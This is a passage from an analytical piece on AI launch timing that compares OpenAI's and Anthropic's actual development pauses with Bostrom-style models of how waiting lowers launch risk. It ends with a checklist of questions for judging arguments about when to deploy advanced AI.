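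### How the real delays compare with the models

The table shows how much each delay would lower a 50% launch risk if it postponed the launch by its full length. The last column uses Bostrom's rate of progress for the first months after a system is ready.

| Delay | Length | Percentage points off launch risk at 5% a year | Percentage points off launch risk at 70% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's autumn pause | 11 days | 0.1 | 1.8 |
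| Anthropic's wait before using a new model | 14 days | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least 6 weeks | 0.3 | 6.5 |
| Longest wait Amodei recommended | 90 days | 0.6 | 12.8 |

In the worked example, the best wait is nine years for people alive today and 64 years for the long future, which are about 300 and 2,000 times as long as OpenAI's pause. Even 90 days is only a fifth of the final pause in Bostrom's main scenario.

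Short delays can still be worthwhile for everyone. About 2.4 million people, or 0.03% of the world's population, die in 14 days. If launching today carried a 50% risk, it would save only half of them on average. Waiting 14 days would lower that risk by 0.1 percentage points, a gain several times larger than the loss from waiting. If the launch risk were 5%, the same delay would lower it by only 0.01 points, about a third of what people alive today would lose by waiting.

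These delays also affect the development of today's models and may not change the launch date. If competitors carry on, a company that stops for 11 days may fall 11 days behind. Such delays are useful partly as practice, since they show whether a company can stop when stopping puts it at a disadvantage. OpenAI says its pause came "at a real competitive cost".

The pause that Altman and Brockman propose has no fixed length, which makes it more like the launch threshold in the models. A company would stop until it could show that the danger was low enough. This is better than choosing a date in advance, because nobody knows how quickly safety research will progress. But someone still has to decide how much danger is acceptable. In the worked example, the limit is 32% for people alive today and 1.9% for the long future, and nobody can choose between them by measuring an AI model.

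### Questions to ask about any argument on timing

- Whose interests count, and how much weight do future people get?
- Does the stated risk mean deaths, permanent loss of control, or both?
- How much would a year of waiting lower that risk, and what work would lower it?
- How many people would die during the wait, and could some other disaster end humanity's future first?
- Is the alternative to launching today a launch next year, a launch in fifty years, or no launch at all?
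- Who would stop, who would carry on, and who would be in charge at the end?
- What would end the pause, and how likely is it that nothing would?
- Who gets to decide, and have the people at risk had any say?
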